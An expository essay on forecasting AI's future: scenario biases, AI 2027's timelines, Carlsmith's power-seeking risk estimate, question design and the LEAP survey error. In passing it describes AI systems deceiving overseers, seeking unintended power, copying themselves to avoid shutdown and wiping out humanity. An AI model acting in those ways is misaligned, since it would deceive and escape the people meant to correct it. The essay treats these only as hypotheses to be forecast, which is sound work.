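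Stories about the future usually rely on causes more than resemblance. Tversky and Kahneman described a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, and asked whether he was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. 58% wrongly chose the second description, in which his age helps to explain the heart attack. The error rate fell to 29% when the person over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., whose age explains nothing about Mr F.'s heart attack.

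They then tested the idea at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates, which limits the pull of a few very high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion with the suspension. The analysts' estimates were therefore more than three times as high for the combined scenario, even though it includes the suspension.

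In a similar pair of questions, the estimated probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption was 0.22% when no cause was given and 0.36% when a dramatic rise in oil prices was added as the cause. Students gave a 2.2% probability to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, while other students gave 3.1% to a flood of that size caused by an earthquake in California.

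No forecaster in Istanbul saw both versions, so none of them contradicted themselves. Those asked about Poland are very unlikely to have needed a reminder that events there could lead to a diplomatic break, since they were professional analysts and Poland had been under martial law for seven months. If the question did remind them of a route that the other group had overlooked, their higher estimate was reasonable, but it still depended on how much of the story the question included. The experiment is weaker evidence about how large the distortion would be for a future that people already consider fairly likely, because all these estimates were below 1%.

 

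The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many of these biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman had already found a similar effect. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% gave the narrower group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100 fell into each group, only 25% made this error. The year 2030 will come only once, but a forecaster can still imagine 100 futures that fit the present evidence and estimate how many contain each event.

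### Spelling out the possibilities

A story adds requirements to an event. An author can also list different ways for the same event to happen, which shouldn't change its probability, because the event already includes everything on the list. But Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, found that people judge the event to be more likely when they are given such a list.

In one of their experiments, people estimated on average that natural causes account for 58% of American deaths. Other people estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%. Part of such a rise may come from people's tendency to split their estimates equally among the options they see, but the theory attributes it to what a description brings to mind.

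On this account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and the judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)),

where s is the support, or weight of evidence, that each description calls up. Suppose the case for rapid AI progress has a weight of 2 in someone's mind and the case against it has a weight of 8. That person will say 2/10, or 20%. A report that describes three routes to rapid progress might raise the weight in favour to 4, which gives 4/12, or 33%. A report that describes power shortages, export controls and disappointing research might instead raise the weight against to 12, which gives 2/14, or 14%. An author can therefore move the answer in either direction by choosing which side to describe at length.

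The theory has limits. It implies that when there are only two possibilities, the probabilities people give them will add up to 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that, so no standard discount for vivid description can correct a survey.

### Tetlock's experts on Canada and Japan

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts imagine various ways Canada might break up and various futures for the Japanese economy, and compared their probabilities before and after these scenario exercises. The economist Bryan Caplan reports in *Mind Wide Open* that the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% at the start, but that the average expert's total was 158% after the Canadian exercise.

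Tetlock's explanation resembles support theory. "Canada disintegrates" is abstract, but an expert can picture a specific story in which Quebec leaves, the Maritime provinces try to stay with Ontario and Alberta considers joining the United States. Each such story seems believable while the expert is thinking about it, and it takes effort to keep all the other possibilities in mind.

LeCompte, reviewing Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that people overestimated a scenario's probability more when it was more detailed. The overestimate was larger for scenarios that involved change than for those that continued the status quo, and larger among specialists than among educated outsiders. It was also larger among "foxes", Tetlock's term for flexible and self-critical thinkers, than among "hedgehogs", who explain events through one big idea. Foxes usually forecast better,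 but their willingness to entertain strange possibilities made them more prone to this error.

Dividing every figure by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100%, so that a 40% chance became 25%. But the dramatic futures would still look too likely relative to the dull one, because the exercise had inflated them more.

The experts also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, but this is weaker evidence than their totals above 100%. A total of 158% is a mistake whatever happens, while two countries provide too few outcomes to measure calibration. Quebec's voters, for example, rejected sovereignty in 1995 by only about one percentage point, so an expert who had given secession a substantial chance was not obviously wrong.

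Later work suggests that people can learn to use scenarios without this damage. *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (Wicke, Dhami and colleagues, 2019) describes two studies in which scenario training improved the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts, measured by Brier scores. The training told forecasters to imagine more futures, as Tetlock's experts did, but it also included two safeguards that his experts lacked. It taught forecasters to make their probabilities add up and to avoid predicting too much change.

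Wicke and colleagues also asked 40 Turkish students to write scenarios about what would follow if Turkey banned Syrian refugees from entering. Turkey banned them a few weeks later, and 45% of the forecasts in the students' first scenarios came true within six months. The students gave no probabilities, so the result can't show whether they believed their stories too readily.

### The story and the speed of *AI 2027*

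*AI 2027* links its events by cause and effect, as the Istanbul scenarios did, and that structure made those scenarios persuasive. An American company builds AI that speeds up its own research, China steals one of the models, and the resulting race gives the company a reason to continue when its AI shows signs of deception. In one ending the AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other people slow development and keep control.

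*AI 2027* presents its story as a best guess at what might happen and warns that uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. Its companion forecasts give probabilities for some parts of the story. One gives a range of dates for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the work of the best programmers at an AI company, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. In the story, this AI exists by March 2027. After allowing for factors outside their models, the forecasters gave median dates from 2028 to the early 2030s. Another companion forecast assumes the March 2027 date and estimates that superintelligence would follow in about a year.

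Suppose a reader gives a 40% chance to a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. The reader also thinks China steals a leading model in a quarter of those futures, and that the company's dispute over slowing down goes roughly as the story describes in a fifth of the futures with both. The chance of all three is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 2%. Someone who finds the espionage far-fetched has good reason to lower the 2% but not the 40%. A forecast of "something at least this fast" includes futures with no theft, a different leading company or even faster progress. The forecast still has to specify a milestone, because a superhuman coder could arrive on time and superintelligence ten years late.

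*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous critic titotal, challenges the scenario's speed by examining the calculations behind its forecast of a superhuman coder. One calculation extrapolates the length of the tasks AI can complete. In one version of that model, each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5 and the one after that about four. Infinitely many doublings therefore take only 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50 months, in total, so the model reaches tasks of unlimited length by a fixed date. Titotal shows that the starting point makes surprisingly little difference to the forecast, and also argues that the curve fits past data badly.

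Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but defended the idea that progress will accelerate. He argued that a system that can handle sufficiently long projects may need few new skills to handle longer ones. That is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but not for the specific figure of 10%.

By the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, had built a new model whose forecast for the full automation of coding was about three years later than the old model's. In February 2026 the group graded the story's predictions for 2025. Most of the qualitative ones were on track, but the measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the story, for example, AI agents score 85% on a standard test of software repairs by the middle of 2025, while the best actual score that summer was about 75%. At 65% of the predicted pace,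 the superhuman coder would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028.

The grade for 2025 is a self-assessment, and it covers the least dramatic part of the story. A good grade for that year is some evidence about the speed of progress, but almost none about whether spies will steal a model.

The group's dates have since moved closer to the original ones. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow development. Before that, even the author with the earliest date had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In the update, they also put the chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They relied mainly on an estimate of how much AI was already accelerating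 research at one laboratory. All these forecasts are about how soon AI will reach these abilities, so the year in the scenario's title could be right even if most of the plot doesn't happen.

### When long chains give too little

People tend to underrate the chance that at least one of many safeguards will fail. If ten independent safeguards each have a 90% chance of holding, all ten will hold only 35% of the time, so at least one will fail 65% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging by scenarios makes an outcome reached through a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways.

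The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known step-by-step estimate of AI risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He used six premises to estimate how likely it was that AI systems would, by 2070, seek power in unintended ways and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

| Premise, assuming all those above it | Probability | Product so far |
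|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI that plans and understands strategy | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek unintended power are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
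| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the premises' probabilities can have a large combined effect. With the six figures at 80%, 90%, 60%, 80%, 60% and 95%, the result is 20%, almost four times the original. When Carlsmith used low and high values throughout, he got results from about 0.1% to about 40%. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who reviewed the report, used the same premises and got roughly 75%.

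Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, calls the general problem the "multiple stage fallacy". His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall (0.5^6). Trump won, though one result can't prove that 2% was too low. But surviving the first three stages would show that something was wrong with the case against him, so his chances at the last three should have been higher. If they were 80%, 90% and 95%, with the first three still at 50%, his overall chance would be 8.6%.

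Yudkowsky thinks people who use long chains of steps make three mistakes. They don't update enough on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, they hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, and they forget that the outcome might not need every step. As a result, an author can make almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

To avoid the first mistake, a forecaster can imagine learning that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith's fifth premise concerns a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage. That damage would be evidence that AI is powerful and hard to control, which raises the chance of worse, but it would also be a severe warning that governments may act on, which lowers the chance. Carlsmith stated each probability as conditional on the previous premises, so his method isn't itself fallacious. The dispute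 is about whether 40% is a good estimate for that world.

Forecasters can address the missing steps by looking for other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's product covers only catastrophes in which AI seeks power that nobody meant it to have, but people might also use obedient AI to seize power for themselves. If that second route had an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, adding it to Carlsmith's 5% would make the chance of at least one of the two 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or just under 8%.

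But searching for routes to disaster also means unpacking it into detailed scenarios, which is how Tetlock's experts ended up with probabilities that added up to 158%. A forecaster can check for both errors by breaking down the good outcome with equal care and estimating its probability separately. If the chance of catastrophe comes out at 5% and the chance of avoiding it at 60%, the forecaster has either set the probabilities of the steps too low in at least one chain or missed a route. If the two add up to 130%, the forecaster has probably judged too many of the stories likely.

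## How can a loosely described future be turned into questions with definite answers?

Breaking a forecast into steps helps only if people can later agree on whether each step happened. Carlsmith's phrase "highly capable AI" is as open to argument as "rapid progress". Organisers of forecasting tournaments had the same problem in politics and economics, where they couldn't rank forecasters until they had questions with undisputed answers.

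### What the tournaments taught about wording

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, began a four-year forecasting tournament as part of its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme. Five research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on about 500 questions about world affairs. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. It recruited thousands of volunteers and identified the first superforecasters.

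Ordinary commentary is much harder to score. In November 2010 a group of economists and commentators published an open letter to Ben Bernanke, chair of the US Federal Reserve, warning that its bond purchases would "risk currency debasement and inflation". The letter didn't say how high inflation would go or by when, so nobody could prove it wrong. Inflation stayed low, but when Bloomberg's reporters contacted the signatories four years later, those who answered stood by the letter, and some said the inflation could still come.

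Decision analysts check for this kind of vagueness with the clairvoyance test, which goes back to Ronald Howard of Stanford University. They imagine a clairvoyant who can see every fact about the future but can't read minds. A question passes if she could answer it without asking what you meant. "Will AI cause mass unemployment by 2030?" fails, because she would have to ask how many people must be out of work and how much of that unemployment AI must have caused. "Will US unemployment exceed 8% in December 2030?" is much better, though she would still have to ask whether you meant the first official figure or a later revision.

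A usable question needs a deadline, a named source and rules for odd cases. For example, a government shutdown in autumn 2025 stopped the US Bureau of Labor Statistics from surveying households for October, so that month has no official unemployment rate. Any open question about that rate needed a fallback, such as averaging the rates for September and November or cancelling the question.

Careful wording makes a question easier to settle, but the questions that are easiest to settle often miss what people care about. Tetlock calls this a trade-off between rigour and relevance. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, discusses an ACE question that asked forecasters whether French or Swiss investigators would find elevated levels of polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. The Swiss team did, which settled the question. Most people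 wanted to know whether someone had murdered Arafat, and that remained in dispute because the French investigators attributed the polonium to natural sources.

People who write forecasting questions about AI often face the trade-off. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a long list of questions proposed for forecasting platforms, marks some as possibly too difficult to settle. It suggests leaving these to a "resolution council", which would decide them by judgment.

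### Three questions for "an effective collaborator"

The Forecasting Research Institute's moderate scenario includes the sentence "AI is an effective collaborator". The clairvoyant would ask with whom the AI collaborates, on what kind of work, and how much it must help. Here are three ways to make the sentence precise, each with a deadline at the end of 2030.

The first question is about speed. Will a randomised trial with at least 500 professionals, from three or more occupations, find that those with AI finish their usual work in half the time or less, at the same quality? Graders must not know who used AI. If several such trials exist, the largest counts.

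The second question is about what the person adds. Will a professional working with AI produce better work than either the professional or the AI alone, in the largest trial that compares all three? The question is void if nobody has run such a trial.

The third is whether at least half of respondents to Gallup's last survey of American workers in 2030 will say that they use AI at work every day. If Gallup has stopped asking, the closest comparable national survey counts instead.

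| Question | What "yes" leaves open | What "no" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | Whether the person contributed anything or merely watched | Whether AI improves quality instead of speed |
| Better together | Whether the gain is large enough to matter | Whether AI is too weak to help, or so strong that people only get in its way |
| Daily use | Whether the help is any good | Whether AI is capable but employers forbid it |

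The first question is closest to the everyday meaning of "effective", but it can't distinguish moderate from rapid progress, because an AI that does the whole job also saves time. The second can distinguish them, because an AI that outperforms every professional gains little from a human partner. The third is the easiest to settle but fits the scenarios least well, because it measures adoption, which they don't address.

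These questions also depend on evidence that outsiders can see. *Hurtling through 2026*, a set of graded forecasts, includes one about AI making a computer game from a single paragraph of instructions. Online shops already sold games that their makers advertised as almost entirely AI-made. The forecaster suspected that most had needed much more human help than one paragraph, but players can't tell from the finished game how much help it needed.

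A survey could combine the three questions by counting AI as an effective collaborator if at least two of the answers are yes. A forecaster who gives yes answers probabilities of 80%, 50% and 60%, and treats the answers as independent, gets 70% for the combined event. The answers aren't independent, because better AI would make a yes to the first and third questions more likely. The 70% forecast could be scored in January 2031, but someone could reasonably object that the rule would count a world with daily use and quick work as collaboration even if the humans added nothing.

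### How far ahead forecasters can see

Even a perfectly worded question can be too far in the future for anyone to answer well. In the ACE tournament, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, so skilled forecasters can predict somewhat further ahead. But nearly all the questions closed within about a year. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance at around five years.

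Some of this decline is not the forecaster's fault. A meteorologist asked about rain on a date next March can only give the usual share of rainy days in March. Forecasters of AI in 2050 don't have even a base rate like this, because nobody has a record of how often rapid AI progress happens.

Direct evidence about longer periods is scarce because researchers have to wait for the outcomes. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues graded forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that reached up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. An edge over such a long period is encouraging, but Tetlock's team deliberately picked two subjects in which change is slow and rare, unlike AI.

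AI has recently been difficult to forecast even a year or so ahead. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd includes himself among those who underestimated it. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year, and AI had solved one by November.

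The errors mostly ran in one direction, so a superforecaster's record in geopolitics is a weaker credential for forecasting AI than it looks. Still, events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, and 18 months of surprises that share a cause are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than the same number of unrelated ones. No one can check the longer forecasts yet. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that the field has no settled forecasts for measuring calibration on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

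### Clusters and conditional trees

When a large question is distant and vague, forecasters can ask smaller related questions that resolve sooner. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* takes this idea from Peter Scoblic and Tetlock, who wanted to combine scenario planning with forecasting. Planners first write their scenarios, then look for clusters of questions that offer "early, forecastable indications of which envisioned future is likely to emerge".

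Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress by 2030 a 20% chance. As an early sign, she uses AI completing several-week software projects without help, the point at which Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners rethink slower scenarios. She thinks this has an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2027 if the world is heading for rapid progress, and a 30% chance otherwise. The sign therefore has a 40% chance of appearing (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3). If it appears by then, her probability for rapid progress should rise to 0.16/0.40, or 40%. If it doesn't, her probability should fall to 0.04/0.60, or about 7%.

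A second sign would change her estimate again, but she can't count it as independent evidence if it mostly repeats the first. For example, two coding benchmarks that rise together provide less than twice the evidence of one. The cluster of signs also doesn't settle what "rapid" means, because the 80% and the 30% already depend on how she interprets the word.

The Forecasting Research Institute has a more systematic way to find the small questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Conditional Trees* on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a world population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Every interviewee gave a probability for extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability substantially. By default,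 the events formed a sequence with stages at three dates before 2100, each stage a stronger warning than the last. The interviewers first used 2030, 2050 and 2070, but those years didn't suit people who expected AI to advance quickly, so they began asking interviewees to propose their own.

The interviewees supplied ideas, and a separate team drafted several versions of a question for each one and compared them. The team checked whether a version could give the wrong answer in some cases, how practical it would be to settle, and how much effort forecasters would need to answer it. The vague worry that AI might take power away from people became a question whose answer is yes if any of five things happens by 2030. One is that AI systems in some country keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Another is that they restrict the movement of more than 3%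 of residents for three months or longer.

This produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their probability of extinction would change if it happened or didn't. McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to compute each question's "value of information", the amount by which a forecaster expects the answer to change their mind. They also expressed this value as a percentage of the maximum, which a question would reach if its answer removed all uncertainty about extinction.

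Squared errors, as in the Brier score, give a simple version of the calculation. A forecaster who gives an event a probability p and means it expects a squared error of p(1 − p). At 10%, that is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. Suppose a warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing, and that it would raise her 10% to 30%, while its absence would lower it to 5%. Her expected error once she knows the answer is

0.2 × (0.3 × 0.7) + 0.8 × (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.042 + 0.038 = 0.080.

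The question removes 0.010 of the original 0.090, or 11%. By the same method, asking about a sign that would raise her probability to 90% but has only one chance in a thousand of appearing removes about 0.7%. A question can be nearly worthless when its answer is almost certain in advance, even if the unlikely answer would change her probability a lot.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Nine of the new questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions closing by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. The best new question, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response, scored 6.34% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

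The comparison was somewhat unequal because the interviewees were looking for signs of extinction and could win $1,000 for a good one, whereas people on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them for their own sake. The figure of nine is rough, since there were only eight forecasters and some of their estimates were snap judgments. The superforecasters were also predicting how their own opinions would change, and in 2030 they may not change them in the way they expected to in 2023. Even the best question would leave about 94% of the uncertainty unresolved.

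That last result agrees with *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, in which the institute brought together people worried about AI risk and people sceptical of it. One of their best questions for 2030 was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But the answers to even the strongest near-term questions could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Most of the disagreement was about things that no event before 2030 would settle.

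Trees also require conditional forecasts, which are harder than ordinary ones. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win the next election. The answer may be yes simply because a bad economy helps the opposition win. Such a correlation is still useful as a warning sign, but it doesn't show a minister what a policy would change.

The work also requires many estimates. Ten yes-or-no indicators have 1,024 possible combinations, and no human panel will estimate them one by one. AI forecasters could, and they now match the best people on ordinary questions. But they did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions about a year earlier, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought they still trailed the top superforecasters.

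### An Atari game and a model Ferrari

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, hosts the best-known attempts to give AGI exact criteria. In January 2020 a user called Anthony, in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), set four conditions that a single AI system must meet. The word "weakly" signals that meeting them would fall short of full AGI. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four conditions as met.

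| Condition for "weakly general" AI | Mollick's count, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation | Met by GPT-4.5 |
| Work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, in a test called the Winograd Schema Challenge | Met by GPT-3 |
| Beat 75% of students on the maths part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams | Met by GPT-4 |
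| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Not met |

The count is generous because it combines results from three different models, while the question requires a single model to pass all three tests. Later models could surely do that, but outsiders can't verify that a model was trained on fewer than ten exam papers, as the question also requires, because companies train their models on much of the internet and seldom publish what was in the data.

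The Atari game is the oddest obstacle. Metaculus still listed the question as open in the middle of 2026, with a median date of September 2027. By the end of 2026, AI had solved a Millennium Problem. The same systems may well be able to handle a game from 1984, but someone has to run the test under the stated rules. AI companies have little commercial reason to do so, so the forecast is partly about whether anyone will run the test.

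A harder question followed in August 2020. To qualify, according to Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, a system must survive two hours of questioning, using text, images and audio, by judges who are trying to expose it as an AI. It must also average 90% on a broad test of knowledge, reach a required score on a benchmark of programming problems and, if equipped with suitable robotic parts, assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions.

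Language models scored above 90% on the knowledge test in 2024, and the models of late 2026 easily solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews. Only the long interrogation and the car remain. In February 2025 the median date on Metaculus was April 2030. It moved to June 2033 that October, then back to November 2030 by the middle of 2026. AI kept improving throughout, so these shifts are difficult to explain if people were forecasting only the general power of AI. Views about robotics and the chance of a suitable demonstration probably account for some of the movement.

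Few readers get as far as the conditions. When the weak question's median stood at 2026, the news site The Decoder ran the headline *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. But passing an exam, a game, a pronoun test and a chat doesn't amount to having a human-like mind. Some critics think even the harder question, with its Ferrari task, sets too low a bar. Longterm Wiki notes that a system could pass every test and still lack the independence to replace a worker. In a tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the market's author would not feel comfortable describing the system that passes as AGI.

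Anthony's criteria have aged badly, but having no criteria is worse. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". The AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts. A critic can't test Huang's statement, but someone who thinks the Atari condition in Anthony's criteria is silly can propose a better one.

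### The Five Worlds of AI

Metaculus users started with a concept and wrote conditions for it, whereas *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, starts with stories. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls. AI changes life on the scale of the Industrial Revolution in both Futurama and AI-Dystopia, mostly for the better in the first and for the worse in the second. In the last two worlds, AI no longer needs people, and it treats them kindly in Singularia but wipes them out in Paperclipalypse.

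Aaronson and Barak modelled their five scenarios on the five worlds that Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995, each of which corresponds to a different answer to open problems in mathematics. Exactly one of Impagliazzo's worlds is real, whether or not anyone knows which, but Aaronson and Barak wrote that the future could be a mixture of their scenarios, or none of them, or could pass from one to another. They declined to give probabilities.

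Forecasters have turned Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds into questions with set end dates. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) is due to settle on 1 January 2050. Users of Manifold, where people bet with play money, created two versions that run until 2150. *Which AI future will we get?* will be settled by its creator, who promises to choose the closest world, or a mixture in a borderline case. *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* will be settled by the site's moderators in 2150.

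| World | Metaculus, mid-2025 | Manifold, author decides | Manifold, moderators decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 6% | 10% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 19% | 38% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 30% | 7% |

The two Manifold markets use the same five descriptions and the same year, but the probability of extinction or something similar is four times as high in one as in the other. We shouldn't read much into this difference. Hardly anyone expects to collect winnings in 2150, especially if Paperclipalypse occurs, so traders have little reason to correct a bad price. The first market's creator calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market" and plans to use its probabilities as a guide when resolving it. Traders there can therefore do well by guessing what other traders will believe, whatever happens to the world.

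With better rules, some of the worlds could become questions with definite answers. Paperclipalypse could use the definition of extinction from the conditional trees. AI-Fizzle needs a threshold for AI's economic impact and a rule for what happens if a world war stops progress, a case one Manifold trader raised.

Futurama and AI-Dystopia are harder to turn into questions with definite answers because, as Aaronson and Barak concede, the same future could be Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others. The clairvoyant could watch every day of 2050 and would still have to ask whose view of it to use. When the physicist John Preskill asked them where the world of cyborgs was, Aaronson answered that it probably belonged to Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether you regard such a life as heaven, hell or neither.

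The simplest fix is to merge the two scenarios. The Metaculus forecasts would then add up to about 52% for a revolution that leaves civilization recognizable, and separate questions could cover measures such as median income or the share of people living in democracies.

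## What if a panel of experts decides which scenario came true?

Forecasters can also leave a description loose and let a group of people vote on whether it came true, which is called intersubjective resolution. The Forecasting Research Institute chose this method for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. A vote produces a result even for a phrase like "an effective collaborator", without anyone having to measure anything. But forecasting a vote differs from forecasting AI progress, and the institute confused the two when it first published its results.

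### How a share of the votes became a probability

In LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, experts predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the general level of AI progress. On average, they expected 28% to choose "slow" and 23% to choose "rapid", which leaves 49% for "moderate".

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presented these answers as chances. It reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of a world that most closely resembled the rapid scenario, and contrasted this with the heads of leading AI companies, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. A footnote instead described the answers as the probability that panellists would choose each scenario. The question respondents saw, which was about a percentage of panellists, appeared only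 in the appendix.

Within days of the report's release on 10 November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the report often dropped the words "best matching". Without them, a reader would think experts had given a 23% chance that everything in the rapid scenario would happen. Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, agreed to restore the words. Bouchard also objected to the list of options, because he thought the slow scenario assumed far too much progress.

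On 20 November Bouchard added the objection about votes. Suppose one person is barely confident that 30% of the panel will choose "slow", and another is nearly certain of it. Both will answer 30%, so the answer can't be either person's probability of anything. Bouchard compared this to an election forecast: if a model predicts that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote, his chance of winning might well be 90%, not 55%.

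Bouchard had trouble getting this point across, and titotal took over the argument. By 2 December the institute had changed the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. A few days later titotal explained the mistake at length in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*.

### Three questions and their answers

A survey can ask how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice, or what share of the panel will choose "rapid", as LEAP did.

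Take a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens. If it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway, because some panellists are easily impressed. The average share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 20.7% + 15.4% = 36.1%.

She thinks either 90% or 20% of the panel will vote this way, so she doesn't expect the share to be 36.1%. Her best answer depends on how the survey grades it. If the penalty is the square of the error, she should give the average, 36.1%, because squaring heavily penalizes a 70-point error. If the penalty is the size of the error, she should give the median, 20%, because she thinks it has a 77% chance of being exactly right.

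| What the survey asks | Her best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to get the most votes? | 23% |
| What share will choose "rapid", graded by squared error? | 36.1% |
| What share will choose "rapid", graded by absolute error? | 20% |

"Rapid" gets the most votes only if progress really is rapid. It can't win with 20% of the votes, because the other 80% is split between two scenarios, so at least one of them gets 40% or more.

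LEAP grades forecasts of this kind by squared error, so a forecaster who understood the question and wanted the best score would have answered 36.1%. The original report would then have presented her answer as a 36.1% chance of rapid progress, more than one and a half times her real belief of 23%. Answering 23% would have raised her expected penalty by about 20%.

The chance of rapid progress and the chance that "rapid" wins the vote can also differ if the panel as a whole might choose wrongly. Titotal gives an example with the same percentages, in which rapid progress has a 23% chance. If "rapid" has a 90% chance of winning when progress is rapid and a 20% chance when it isn't, its overall chance of winning is 36.1%. If the panel instead errs 10% of the time in either direction, that chance is 28.4%. Errors like these raise low probabilities and lower high ones, so an 80% chance of rapid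 progress would give "rapid" a 74% chance of winning.

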